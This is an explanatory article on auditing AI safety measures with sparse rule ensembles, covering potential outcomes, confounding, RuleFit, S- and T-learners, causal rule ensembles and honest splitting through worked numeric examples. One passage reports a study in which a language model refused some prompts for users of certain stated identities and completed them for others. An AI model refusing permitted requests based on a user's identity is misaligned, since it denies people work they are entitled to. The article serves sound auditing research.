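# Finding user groups that an AI safety measure harms: sparse rule ensembles as an audit method

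## How a safety measure can help on average and harm some users

A safety measure is a change that an operator makes to a deployed AI system to reduce harm. The operator of a chatbot might add a stricter mode for sensitive topics, filter offensive replies, show a warning or ban certain requests. To find out whether the change works, the operator can apply it to some users but not others and compare the two sets (the "arms") on an outcome such as a wellbeing score a month later. The difference between the arms' mean outcomes is an estimate of the measure's average effect. An operator who relies only on this estimate will keep the measure if the average effect looks good.

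The average effect of a safety measure can be positive while some users end up worse off. Suppose that 90% of users gain 4 points from a stricter mode and the other 10% lose 6. The average effect is a gain of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 points, and nobody could tell from that figure alone that one user in ten would have been better off without the measure. If the majority still gained 4 points each, the average would stay positive for any loss under 36 points each among the other 10%.

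An auditor who suspects that a safety measure harms some users has to identify those users. One possible tool is a sparse rule ensemble, a statistical model that adds up the weights of many short if-then rules, such as "account under 30 days old and used at night". The model sets most of the weights to zero, so a person can read the few rules that remain. The question is whether an auditor can use such models to find the harmed groups from the data that a deployed system produces.

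### Two outcomes for every user

Statisticians define two potential outcomes for each user. Y(1) is the outcome the user would have with the measure, and Y(0) is the outcome they would have without it. The measure's effect on that user is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If higher scores are better, a positive difference is a benefit.

Nobody can observe the same user's outcome both with and without the stricter mode over the same period. Dominici, Bargagli-Stoffi and Mealli (2020) stress in *From Controlled to Undisciplined Data* that comparing the same person before and after does not solve this problem. A user whose distress eases in the month after the stricter mode came on might have recovered anyway. The effect is the difference between the user's distress that month and what it would have been that month without the stricter mode, not the change from the month before.

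The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all users, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. A group effect is the same mean taken only over users who share given characteristics X, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], and is also called the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as one formula that uses different amounts of information about users. Using no information gives the average effect, and using everything on record about a user gives the finest group effect that the data can support. Finer groups preserve more of the variation between users, but their effects are harder to estimate.

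A group effect is an average, however narrowly the group is defined, and individuals within the group can differ. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out how much one can learn about individuals from data when the outcome is either good or bad. If half the users in each arm of an experiment do well, the measure may have changed nothing for anyone, or it may have helped half the users and harmed the other half. The data would be the same in both cases, even in a perfect experiment with unlimited users.

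What the data do give is a range for the share of users harmed. Write μ₀(X) and μ₁(X) for the proportion of users with characteristics X who do well without and with the measure, and τ(X) = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) for the group effect. Kallus proved that the harmed share lies between

−E[min(τ(X), 0)] and E[min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X))],

and that no tighter range is possible without further assumptions. Take a group in which the proportion doing well falls from 70% to 60%. At least 10% of the group must have been better off without the measure, because otherwise the proportion could not have dropped by that much. At most 40% were, because every harmed user is among the 40% who do badly with it.

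If a measure's true average effect on a group is negative, it must have harmed at least one user in the group, but a positive average doesn't show that any particular user was unharmed. Rule ensembles are used to find groups with negative average effects, so they will miss harm scattered among users whose records look alike, as will any other method that uses the same records.

### A change of sign and a change of size

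A reversal is a group effect whose sign is opposite to that of the average effect. Statisticians call it a qualitative interaction. Zhao, Small and Su (2017), in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*, contrast it with a quantitative interaction, in which the effect varies in size between groups but keeps the same sign. In one of their examples, tranexamic acid, a drug for injured patients, lowered the risk of bleeding to death when doctors gave it within three hours of injury and raised that risk when they gave it later. In another, interferon improved survival in late-stage kidney cancer and worsened it in the early stage.

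Operators should treat a group that the measure harms differently from one that it helps less than others. In the running example, an operator who exempts the losing 10% from the stricter mode raises the average gain from 3 points to 3.6. In a different population, 90% of users might gain 3.2 points and 10% gain 1.2. The average is again 3, but exempting the smaller group would lower it to 2.88 and take away a benefit its members had. If an auditor reports only that "the effect differs between users", the operator can't tell whether to exempt the group that does worse.

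That division holds only when the sign of the effect is all that matters. Bi and colleagues point out that once the decision accounts for burden or a minimum worthwhile benefit, differences in the size of the effect can also change the best choice. If an age check burdens each user by the equivalent of 2 points, and the outcome score leaves that burden out, the group with the gain of 1.2 is worse off overall. In *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling*, Wilson (2026) handles this by having the analyst test whether a group's effect lies above or below a chosen threshold. A threshold of zero tests the sign of the effect. A slightly negative threshold suits cases in which ruling out catastrophic harm matters more than proving a benefit, and a positive one suits measures that use up some resource. Whatever the threshold, showing that a small group's effect lies below it takes a lot of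 data.

Two other patterns can be mistaken for reversals. One is a group that fares badly with or without the measure. Users in acute distress may score low with the stricter mode and lower still without it, in which case the measure helps them. The other is a burden that falls unevenly across groups. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes 706 prompts that a language model completed for users of some stated identities and refused for others. Within that set, refusal rates differed sharply between users who said they were Black and users who said they were white. This is good evidence that identity alone can trigger a refusal, though the researchers picked these prompts because the responses to them were mixed, so the gap within the set overstates the gap across all prompts. It is not evidence of a reversal, which would require comparing how each group fares with the safety filter and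 without it.

### When the data can reveal a group effect

An auditor sees only one potential outcome per user and must infer the other from other users. Dominici and colleagues set out the conditions under which this inference works. For group effects, the conditions are essentially that there are no hidden confounders, every group includes users with and without the safety measure, and there is no spillover between users.

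A hidden confounder is an unrecorded characteristic that affects both who receives the measure and how they fare. For example, OpenAI does not assign ChatGPT's teen protections at random. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, they switch on when a model estimates that an account belongs to someone under 18, and the model may consider the general topics a user talks about and the times of day they use the service. An auditor who has no record of the topics could compare protected users who talk about exam stress with unprotected users who talk about tax returns, and wrongly attribute the difference in mood to the protections.

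Confounding can flip the sign of an estimated effect, and an audit for reversals depends on getting that sign right. Dominici and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures on dog ownership and depression. Of the people who adopt a dog, 83% have severe symptoms a year later, against 78% of those who do not. Yet the dog owners do better both among people who started with severe symptoms and among people who started with mild ones. The overall comparison misleads because the people who were already severely depressed adopted most of the dogs. Random assignment removes the problem, since chance alone then decides who is in which arm.

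Every group must also contain both arms, because if all the users in a group have the measure, there is nobody to compare them with. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that people who give an age under 18 at sign-up receive the safeguards automatically, so that group has no untreated arm. Bi and colleagues warn that both arms can be well represented across the whole population while one is missing or too small in a narrow group. This applies directly to rules, since the auditor uses them to look for narrow groups. The auditor can detect the problem by counting the users in each arm, whereas collecting more data won't reveal a confounder that nobody recorded.

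Spillover occurs when one user's outcome depends on another user's arm. If a student whose chatbot refuses a question asks a classmate whose account has no such restriction, the comparison understates the restriction's effect. The assumption that rules out spillover also requires the measure to be the same for everyone in an arm. If the operator rewrites the stricter mode halfway through the study, the estimate mixes the effects of two versions. Conditions like these often fail when an operator rolls out a measure without an experiment.

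### Why rules, and why not a list of groups

Many modern estimators give each user a score that predicts how much the measure helps or hurts someone with that user's characteristics. In principle, an operator could switch the measure off for users with negative scores. Wilson objects that nobody observes the measure's effect on an individual, so nobody can check an individual's score against the truth. *Causal Rule Ensemble* (Lee, Bargagli-Stoffi and Dominici, 2020) adds that the models behind such scores offer little guidance on which groups account for the variation in the measure's effect.

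A rule is easier to work with. If the auditor reports that the stricter mode harms people with new accounts who use the chatbot at night, an engineer can investigate what the mode does at night, and a second team can check next month's data to see whether similar users are still harmed. Lee and colleagues, writing with public health policy in mind, link this readability to trust and accountability, but they also acknowledge that a handful of simple rules may misrepresent a complicated pattern. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, also accepts some simplification, using an algorithm to condense existing scores into short rules while trading the size of the group against the size of its effect. Wan, Tanioka and Shimokawa (2022), in *Rules Ensemble Method with Group Lasso for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation*, build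 the effect estimate out of rules from the start.

An auditor who could list every group worth checking would not need a method for finding them. Data scientists still tend to put groups together by hand from what they already know, according to *Divisi* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring subgroups. A recent example is *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), which reports trials of a comment filter at the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. The researchers recognised that a filter that helped some users and hindered others could show no overall effect. They therefore split the 100,000 participants in one trial by how often they visited, whether they had posted anything, and whether they had seen offensive comments. They found no strong support for differing effects in any of the three splits, but they tested each split separately. Combined,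 the splits define twelve groups, and harm confined to one of them could have been averaged out in the larger groups the researchers tested.

In the running example, suppose that the 10% of users who lose 6 points are those with new accounts who are active at night. Suppose also that 30% of all accounts are new and 30% of all users are active at night.

| | Used by day | Used at night | Both together |
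|---|---|---|---|
| Account 30 days or older | 50% of users, +4 | 20% of users, +4 | 70% of users, +4 |
| Account under 30 days | 20% of users, +4 | 10% of users, −6 | 30% of users, +0.67 |
| All accounts | 70% of users, +4 | 30% of users, +0.67 | 100% of users, +3 |

An auditor who checks new accounts, old accounts, day users and night users finds a gain in all four groups. The small gains for new accounts and night users might raise suspicion. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a case without even that clue. Their imaginary classifier approves every black man and every white woman, and rejects every black woman and every white man. In a population split evenly by race and by gender, it approves exactly half of each race and half of each gender. They found milder versions of the same failure when they applied standard machine learning methods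 to real data.

An auditor could also list combinations of characteristics, but the list quickly becomes unmanageable. A rule can require, forbid or ignore each characteristic, so twenty yes-or-no characteristics give about 3.5 billion possible rules. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the largest violation in such a collection is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning algorithms often work in practice. They studied audits of classifiers, whose decision about each person is on record. Auditing a safety measure is harder because its effect on each person is not recorded.

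Considering every conceivable group does not solve the problem either. Kearns and colleagues observe that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Similarly, any measure that harms anyone harms the group "users it harmed", but the auditor learns nothing from this. The auditor can keep the search meaningful by restricting it to groups that a short rule can describe.

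A list drawn up in advance limits chance findings because it involves only a few planned comparisons. A search through billions of rules will turn up some that look harmful by chance. Bi and colleagues note that this problem is worst for small groups, whose effects are hard to estimate and easy to "discover". The usual protection is honest splitting, in which the analyst finds the rules in one part of the data and estimates their effects in another.

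## How rule ensembles estimate effects

Rule ensembles began as a way to predict outcomes. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) introduced RuleFit, which takes rules from many decision trees, keeps a few of them, and predicts a user's score by adding up the weights of the rules that apply to that user. An auditor instead needs to estimate how much a safety measure changes that score. Later researchers have adapted RuleFit to do this in at least three ways. Their methods use the two arms (users with the measure and users without it) at different steps, which affects which harmed groups an auditor is likely to miss and which groups an auditor may wrongly report as harmed.

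### RuleFit

RuleFit starts by growing decision trees, which split users by one condition at a time. A tree might separate accounts under 30 days old from older ones, then separate the new accounts used at night from those used by day. At each step the algorithm picks the split that most improves the prediction. The final groups are the tree's leaves, and the prediction for each user is the average outcome in that user's leaf.

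The trees come from gradient boosting. The algorithm fits one tree, adds a small fraction of its predictions to a running total, and fits the next tree to what the total does not yet explain. Wan and colleagues, who took their settings from Friedman and Popescu, grew up to 333 trees in their simulations and added 1% of each tree's predictions. Because each tree explains so little, the next one often picks up a slight variation on the same pattern, which produces many similar rules to choose from.

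RuleFit varies the size of the trees at random so that the rules vary in length. In the version by Wan and colleagues, each tree's number of leaves is 2 plus a random draw from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, rounded down. About 63% of the trees then have two leaves, 23% have three and 14% have four or more. A two-leaf tree makes a single split, so it can yield the rule "account under 30 days old" but not "account under 30 days old and used at night", which takes at least three leaves.

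Every node of a tree except the starting one becomes a rule that combines all the conditions on the path to that node. Rule k, written rₖ(x), equals 1 if a user's characteristics x meet every condition and 0 otherwise. A tree with t leaves has t − 1 splits, each of which creates two nodes, so it yields 2(t − 1) rules. The three-leaf tree described above yields four: old accounts, new accounts, new accounts used at night, and new accounts used by day. At the settings above, 333 trees would yield roughly 1,050 rules, including duplicates.

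Growing trees one split at a time can miss some combinations of traits. In the classifier that Kearns and colleagues imagined, neither race nor gender alone predicts approval, so a first split on either would not improve the tree's predictions, and the algorithm may never split on both. The running example is easier because new accounts and night users each gain less than average from the stricter mode. A tree that splits on one of these traits needs only a split on the other to isolate the harmed group.

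Rules are clumsy at describing steady trends. If wellbeing falls a little with each extra hour of use, it takes many rules to imitate the slope. RuleFit therefore adds each numerical characteristic as a term of its own, after capping it at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles so that a few extreme users cannot dominate:

lⱼ(xⱼ) = min(δⱼ⁺, max(δⱼ⁻, xⱼ)),

where δⱼ⁻ and δⱼ⁺ are the two percentiles. It then rescales these linear terms to a standard deviation of 0.4, to put them on an equal footing with the rules. A rule that is true of a share ρ of users has a standard deviation of √(ρ(1 − ρ)), and if ρ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this averages π/8, or about 0.39.

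The full model is

F(x) = c₀ + Σ cₖ rₖ(x) + Σ dⱼ lⱼ(xⱼ),

where the c's and d's are weights. With a thousand rules, ordinary regression would fit noise and produce an unreadable list. RuleFit uses the lasso, a penalised regression that chooses the weights to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − F(xᵢ))² + λ (Σ |cₖ| + Σ |dⱼ|),

where yᵢ is the outcome of user i. The penalty charges the same amount, λ, for every unit of weight. If the first sliver of weight on a term improves the fit by less than it costs, the term's weight is exactly zero. A higher λ leaves fewer terms, and analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts data left out of the fit.

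The lasso is more likely to drop a rare rule than a common one with the same true weight, which makes small harmed groups harder to detect. The initial improvement in fit from adding a rule is proportional to its true weight times ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of users the rule is true of. To stay in the model under the same penalty, a rule true of 10% of users needs almost three times the weight of a rule true of half of them, and a rule true of 1% needs about 25 times as much. Some software rescales the rules first, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

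### From predictions to effects

If an auditor runs RuleFit on all users and gets the rule "new account used at night, −8", the rule may only mean that these users score low in both arms. To estimate an effect, the auditor must compare predictions with and without the measure. Künzel and colleagues (2019) described two ways to do this, the T-learner and the S-learner, although both ideas are older. Both can use any prediction method.

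A T-learner fits two models. One, μ̂₁(x), uses only the users with the measure, and the other, μ̂₀(x), uses only the users without it. The estimated effect is

τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x).

An S-learner fits a single model, μ̂(x, z), to everyone. The arm is one more input, with z = 1 for users with the measure and z = 0 for the rest. The analyst then asks the model for two predictions per user, changing only z:

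τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0).

RuleFit can be used to estimate effects as a T-learner, with one RuleFit model per arm, but each model grows its own trees and keeps its own rules, so differences between the rules can look like effects. Suppose new accounts score 8 points lower whether or not they have the stricter mode. The model for users with the mode might have the rule "account under 33 days old, −8", while the model for users without it, fitted to slightly different data, puts the cutoff at 30 days. Both models are reasonable, but subtracting the second from the first gives an effect of −8 for accounts aged 30 to 32 days. The auditor would see a harmed group only because the two cutoffs differ.

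The combined list is also hard to interpret. It contains every rule from both models, with the signs of the second model's rules flipped, and few rules appear in both. If "used at night" appears for one arm only, the stricter mode may have changed how night users fare, or the lasso may have narrowly dropped the rule in the other arm. Hiraishi, Tanioka and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Rule Ensemble Method for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effect*, give this ambiguity as a reason to use the same rules in both arms.

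### The same rules in both arms

Wan and colleagues build one set of rules for both arms. They want rules that describe how the effect varies, and nobody observes an effect directly, so they grow the trees on a substitute. Let π(x) be the propensity score, the probability that a user with characteristics x receives the measure. The substitute for a user with outcome y is

ỹ = y / π(x) if the user has the measure, and ỹ = −y / (1 − π(x)) if not.

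This number is almost meaningless for a single user, but its average is the group effect. Among users with characteristics x, a share π(x) have the measure, and their numbers average to their mean outcome divided by π(x). The remaining share, 1 − π(x), do not have it, and their numbers average to minus their mean outcome divided by 1 − π(x). Weighting each average by its share cancels the divisors and leaves the mean outcome with the measure minus the mean outcome without it. This difference is the group effect as long as there are no hidden confounders.

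Suppose an experiment assigns the stricter mode by coin flip, so π = 0.5, and new accounts used at night average 44 points with the mode and 50 without it. Their substitute values average +88 with the mode and −100 without it. The average across both arms is −6, which is the mode's effect on this group.

The substitute values are very noisy, so the trees have to find an effect of a few points among values scattered around plus and minus 100. The noise gets worse when the propensity score is close to 0 or 1. If only 2% of some kind of user receive the measure, the outcome of each user who receives it counts 50 times. Wan and colleagues therefore use the substitute values only to grow the rules and then return to the original outcomes. They took this two-stage procedure from Powers and colleagues (2018), who called it "pollination".

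In the second stage, every rule and every linear term gets two coefficients, one per arm:

F(x, z) = c₀ + z [Σ aₖ rₖ(x) + Σ a′ⱼ lⱼ(xⱼ)] + (1 − z) [Σ bₖ rₖ(x) + Σ b′ⱼ lⱼ(xⱼ)].

Setting z to 1, then to 0, and subtracting gives the effect:

τ(x) = Σ (aₖ − bₖ) rₖ(x) + Σ (a′ⱼ − b′ⱼ) lⱼ(xⱼ).

An ordinary lasso could still keep aₖ and drop bₖ, which would bring back the unmatched lists. Wan and colleagues use the group lasso, which penalizes each rule in proportion to √(aₖ² + bₖ²), the length of the pair, so the two coefficients are kept or dropped together. Their 2023 version in *Statistics in Medicine* uses an adaptive group lasso, according to its title. Adaptive lassos apply different penalties to different terms, usually lighter ones to terms that looked important in a preliminary fit.

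The model has a single intercept, c₀, which cancels in the subtraction. It has no separate term for an effect that all users share, so the rules and linear terms have to represent that effect. In the running example, the rules "under 30 days old" and "30 days or older" could each have a difference of +4, and "under 30 days old and used at night" could have a difference of −10. The harmed group's effect would then be 4 − 10 = −6. If no surviving term applies to a user, that user's estimated effect is zero.

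The group lasso also keeps rules that are unrelated to the effect. If new accounts score 8 points lower in both arms, the rule for new accounts improves the prediction and stays in the model with the pair (−8, −8), whose difference is correctly zero. With real data the pair might come out as (−8.3, −7.6), and the auditor would see an effect of −0.7 that isn't there. The penalty can leave this false effect in place because it pulls both coefficients toward zero, not toward each other.

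### The arm as a splitting variable

Hiraishi and colleagues aim to fix this by estimating only once what the arms have in common, which they call the main effect. In the example, the main effect includes the 8 points by which new accounts trail old ones in each arm. Their method is an S-learner and, despite its name, is separate from the Causal Rule Ensemble of Lee and colleagues. It assumes that users were assigned to the arms at random and does not use a propensity score.

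The trees in this method predict the original outcome, and the arm is one of the variables they can split on. Suppose a tree splits on account age, then splits the new accounts by time of use, then splits the new accounts used at night by arm. It has four leaves and yields six rules. The four rules without an arm condition become main-effect rules. The other two are "new, night, with the measure" and "new, night, without the measure". The method removes the arm condition from both, which leaves a single effect rule, "new account used at night", with a separate coefficient for each arm.

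Write r†ₖ for the main-effect rules, each with one coefficient mₖ, and rₖ for the effect rules, each with the pair aₖ and bₖ. The linear terms belong to the main effect and have one coefficient each. The predictions for the two arms are

μ̂₁(x) = c₀ + Σ mₖ r†ₖ(x) + Σ dⱼ lⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ aₖ rₖ(x)

μ̂₀(x) = c₀ + Σ mₖ r†ₖ(x) + Σ dⱼ lⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ bₖ rₖ(x).

The first three parts are identical, so subtracting the lower line from the upper one removes them:

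τ̂(x) = Σ (aₖ − bₖ) rₖ(x).

For example, suppose the intercept is 50 and the main-effect rule for new accounts has a coefficient of −8. A tree that splits only on the arm gives an effect rule that applies to everyone. Suppose this rule has a coefficient of +4 with the measure and 0 without it, and the effect rule "new account used at night" has a coefficient of −10 with the measure and 0 without it. A user with a new account who is active at night then has a predicted score of 50 − 8 + 4 − 10 = 36 with the measure and 50 − 8 = 42 without it. The estimated effect is 36 − 42 = −6, and the −8 cancels because it is in both scores.

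The main effect would still cancel exactly if the model had estimated it at −5 instead of −8, because the same number appears on both lines. Such an error can still distort the effect estimates indirectly, since the effect rules are left to absorb whatever the main-effect rules fail to explain. Hiraishi and colleagues select both kinds of rule in the same model, penalising the main-effect terms with an ordinary lasso and the paired coefficients with a group lasso.

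They also argue that without main-effect terms, an estimated effect may contain some of the main effect. With unlimited users, subtracting the paired coefficients of Wan and colleagues would also remove the main effect, because both coefficients would contain it equally. But with only a few hundred users, estimating the main effect once from both arms makes a spurious difference less likely.

An S-learner needs larger trees than the method of Wan and colleagues to form the same rule. For a rule that combines account age with time of use, their method needs two splits, and so three leaves, while an S-learner needs a third split, on the arm, and so four leaves. If tree sizes followed the distribution described above, 37% of trees would be large enough for their method and only 14% for the S-learner. An auditor who expects two or three conditions to define the harmed group should allow larger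 trees.

### Estimates first, rules afterwards

The Causal Rule Ensemble of Lee and colleagues reverses the order, first estimating each user's effect by some other method and then looking for rules that describe the estimates. The team revised the paper in May 2024, with Bargagli-Stoffi and Cadei as first authors. The original version recommended Bayesian causal forest as the estimator. The current version lets the analyst choose any estimator and tests six, including S- and T-learners.

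The analyst first splits the users at random into a discovery set and an inference set, a step called honest splitting. The chosen estimator then estimates the effect for each user in the discovery set. Next, the method grows trees that predict these estimates from the users' characteristics. It uses both gradient boosting and random forests, which average many trees grown on random samples of the data. As in RuleFit, the nodes of the trees become rules.

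The analyst limits the search by setting a maximum rule length in advance. With twenty yes-or-no characteristics, a limit of three conditions cuts the number of possible rules from 3.5 billion to 9,920. The method also discards rules that nearly duplicate others, rules true of almost everyone and rules true of very few. An auditor should set the cutoff for rare rules with care, because a 5% cutoff would discard the rule describing a harmed group that makes up 4% of users before the lasso runs.

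The method then fits a lasso that penalizes longer rules more, so a rule with three conditions gets three times the penalty of a rule with one. To avoid depending on one run, it repeats the lasso on many random subsamples of the discovery set, over a range of penalties, and counts how often the lasso selects each rule. It keeps a rule if, for at least one penalty, the lasso selects it in more than a set share of the subsamples. Cutoffs between 60% and 90% usually give similar results. This procedure, called stability selection, also lets the analyst set an upper limit on the expected number of false discoveries.

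That limit does not cover errors already in the estimated effects. The method computes those estimates once, before it draws the subsamples. If a T-learner has produced a false pattern, the pattern will appear in nearly every subsample, so stability selection will classify it as stable.

The last step moves to the inference set. The analyst estimates each user's effect afresh, with the same estimator or a different one, and fits the model

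τ(x) = τ̄ + Σ αₘ rₘ(x),

where τ̄ is the average effect and the rules rₘ are those from the discovery set. This step uses ordinary regression without a penalty, so it does not shrink the coefficients, and it supplies confidence intervals. Each coefficient is a departure from the average effect. In the running example, the average is 3 and the rule "new account used at night" gets −9, which correctly gives the harmed group 3 − 9 = −6. If that is the only rule, everyone else has an estimated effect of 3, although they actually gain 4. The model needs more rules to get their effect right.

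Without honest splitting, chance alone could produce a convincing reversal. Suppose a measure gives every user exactly 3 points and the analyst estimates its effect under 1,000 rules, each with a standard error of 2 points. If the estimates were independent, the lowest would typically be about 6.5 points too low, and the analyst would report a group that loses 3.5 points. Real rules overlap, so the extremes are somewhat milder, but the lowest of 1,000 estimates is still low mostly because of chance. The same rule's estimate would centre on the true value of 3 points if it came from users who were not used in the search.

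Lee and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, their coefficients approach the true values and their confidence intervals become accurate. The proof assumes that the estimates of individual effects also approach the true values. The basic intervals treat those estimates as observed data. To account for the estimates' uncertainty, Lee and colleagues also try repeating the final step on many random subsamples of the inference set.

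Hiraishi and colleagues object that RuleFit does not estimate the effect itself in this method. Its rules are a readable description of the output of another model, which may be a black box. The criticism is fair for the discovery step, but in the inference step of a randomised experiment, the auditor can drop the other model and compare the two arms' mean outcomes among held-out users for whom a rule is true. This comparison also works for rules found by the methods of Wan and Hiraishi. Neither method includes a held-out estimate, so an auditor who uses one should add it.

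Lee and colleagues also note that it can be valuable to identify a subgroup that should avoid a treatment because of severe side effects, but a method set to report only a few subgroups is likely to miss it. An auditor looking for harm should therefore accept a longer list and use the held-out data to remove spurious subgroups. *CRE* (Cadei, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2023) describes an R package for the method, so the auditor does not have to program it.

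### Time until an event, and more than two arms

The methods above were built mainly for numerical outcomes, such as a wellbeing score. In 2022, Wan and colleagues left other kinds of outcome to future work. Their later paper, *Survival causal rule ensemble method considering the main effect*, covers survival outcomes, which record the time until an event. For example, an operator might want to know how long users take to abandon a chatbot after a stricter mode is turned on. Many will still be using it when the study ends, so their full times are unknown, and a method for ordinary scores cannot properly include them. A version for more than two arms followed in 2025. An operator who tests a warning, a filter and a ban against no measure has four arms, and comparing each measure separately with the untreated arm could produce three lists of rules that do not match. The group lasso can prevent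 this mismatch by giving each rule one coefficient per arm and keeping or removing all four together.

### How the methods miss harmed groups and invent them

An S-learner can miss a harmed group because the arm is only one input among many. Suppose again that new accounts score 8 points lower in both arms and make up 30% of users. Splitting everyone by account age reduces the variance of the prediction errors by 0.3 × 0.7 × 8² = 13.4. Once a tree has isolated the new accounts used at night, splitting them by arm reduces the variance by only 0.1 × ¼ × 6² = 0.9, because they are 10% of users and their scores differ by 6 points between two arms of equal size. Boosting eventually makes splits that bring such small improvements. But if individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance patterns in a few thousand users can produce improvements of the same size, and the algorithm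 may fit those instead.

The order of the splits also matters. New accounts gain an average of 0.67 points from the stricter mode. A tree that splits on account age and then immediately on the arm improves the fit by only 0.03, so the algorithm gains almost nothing from that path. If no tree splits on the arm, the estimated effect is zero for everyone. If trees split on the arm only near the start, the harmed users share the general estimate, and the auditor sees an estimated gain of about 3 points for people who lose 6. The rule "new account used at night" may appear in the model as a main-effect rule, but it then cancels out of the effect estimate.

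A T-learner has the opposite weakness. It fits a separate model to each arm and counts any difference between their predictions as an effect, even if the difference comes from model error. This problem is worst when one arm is much smaller than the other, as often happens when operators launch a measure for nearly everyone and withhold it from a small comparison group. Suppose a measure raises every user's score by 3 points, and only 5% of users don't get it. The large arm has enough data for the lasso to keep the rule for new accounts. In the small arm, the lasso drops the rule, so the model predicts the same score for everyone. The T-learner then estimates a different effect for new accounts, although the true effect is the same for all users.

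| | True score without | True score with | True effect | Predicted without | Predicted with | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account 30 days or older (70%) | 50 | 53 | +3 | 47.6 | 53 | +5.4 |
| Account under 30 days (30%) | 42 | 45 | +3 | 47.6 | 45 | −2.6 |
| All accounts | 47.6 | 50.6 | +3 | 47.6 | 50.6 | +3 |

The estimated average effect is exactly right, but 30% of users appear worse off with a measure that helped all of them. An auditor could easily mistake this for the reversal they were looking for.

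The method of Hiraishi and colleagues avoids this mistake if account age enters the model as a main-effect rule, since both arms then share one coefficient. The paired penalty of Wan and colleagues prevents the small arm from losing a rule that the large arm keeps. But the penalty, as written, pulls the coefficient estimated from fewer users closer to zero than the other, so a milder version of the error can remain.

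The Causal Rule Ensemble's results depend on the estimator, and honest splitting does not correct a poor choice. An S-learner that fails to detect a small group in the discovery set will probably fail to detect it in the inference set too, and a T-learner that drops a rule in the small arm of one set will probably also drop it in the small arm of the other.

Augmented inverse probability weighting, one of the six estimators that Lee and colleagues test, can correct both errors. It starts with predictions for each arm and then adjusts them using users' actual outcomes. For a user with the measure, it subtracts the predicted outcome from the actual one, divides the difference by the propensity score and adds the result to the estimated effect. For a user without the measure, it divides the difference by one minus the propensity score and subtracts the result.

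In the table, the new accounts without the measure score 42, 5.6 points below the prediction. They are 5% of the new accounts, so each of their gaps counts 20 times. Averaged over all new accounts, these weighted gaps lower the predicted score without the measure by 5.6 points, to 42. The estimated effect becomes 45 − 42 = +3, which is correct. In general, this estimator works if either the predictions or the propensity scores are right. In a randomised experiment, the operator knows the propensity scores because it sets them.

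The correction makes the estimates noisier, because a few users count 20 times each. It helps most in the inference step, where the rules are already fixed. False reversals usually shrink or vanish in this step, when the auditor estimates them on new users. But this step can't find a harmed group that no rule describes, so an auditor who finds no reversal has to check whether the trees were large enough, and the filters loose enough, for the right rule to appear.

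## What a reported rule does and does not say

A rule ensemble gives the auditor a list of rules, usually each with a coefficient, a support (the share of users for whom the rule is true) and an importance score. The effect on a group depends on the coefficients of all the rules that apply to it. In the running example, the rule "new account used at night" has a coefficient of −10, but those users lose only 6 points because another rule that applies to everyone adds 4. Reading the rules one at a time therefore gives the wrong number, and sometimes the wrong sign, even though the model is correct.

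### Coefficients and group effects

In the methods that give each rule one coefficient per arm, the published number is the difference between the two, δₖ = aₖ − bₖ. Call this the rule's coefficient. A user's estimated effect is the sum of the coefficients of all the rules that are true of that user, plus any linear terms. The group effect for rule k is the average of those sums over everyone who meets the rule. Leaving linear terms aside,

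group effect for rule k = δₖ + Σ δₘ P(rₘ = 1 | rₖ = 1),

where the sum runs over the other rules, and P(rₘ = 1 | rₖ = 1) is the share of rule k's users who also meet rule m. The coefficient equals the group effect only when that sum is zero.

Take a model of the stricter mode with three rules:

- Rule A, "writes in English", is true of 90% of users and has a coefficient of +6.
- Rule B, "active at night", is true of 30% and has a coefficient of −4.
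- Rule C, "sends over 100 messages a day", is true of 10% and has a coefficient of −5.

The rules overlap. Among night users, 80% write in English. Among heavy users (those who meet rule C), 90% write in English and 30% are active at night, so 10% of night users are also heavy users. The average effect is 0.9 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.7 points. The effect is −4 + 0.8 × 6 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.3 points among night users and −5 + 0.9 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.8 points among heavy users.

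| Rule | Support | Coefficient | Effect where the rule is true | Effect where it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: writes in English | 0.9 | +6 | +4.4 | −2.9 |
| B: active at night | 0.3 | −4 | +0.3 | +5.2 |
| C: over 100 messages a day | 0.1 | −5 | −0.8 | +4.2 |

Two of the coefficients are negative, but only heavy users have a negative group effect. Night users gain slightly. Their coefficient of −4 means that they gain 4 points less than users who match them on the other two rules, not that they lose 4 points. Exempting them from the stricter mode would take away a small benefit.

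A larger problem is that no rule in the list describes users who do not write in English. As the last column shows, they lose 2.9 points on average, more than three times as much as heavy users, and the two groups are the same size. The list reflects their loss only indirectly, through a positive coefficient for users who write in English.

Averages over a single rule still hide some of the harm, so the auditor has to look at combinations of rules to see all of it. The overlaps above don't specify how many of the heavy users who are active at night also write in English, so we assume that all of them do.

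| Rules that are true | Share of users | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 60% | +6 |
| A and B | 21% | +2 |
| A and C | 6% | +1 |
| A, B and C | 3% | −3 |
| B only | 6% | −4 |
| C only | 1% | −5 |
| None | 3% | 0 |

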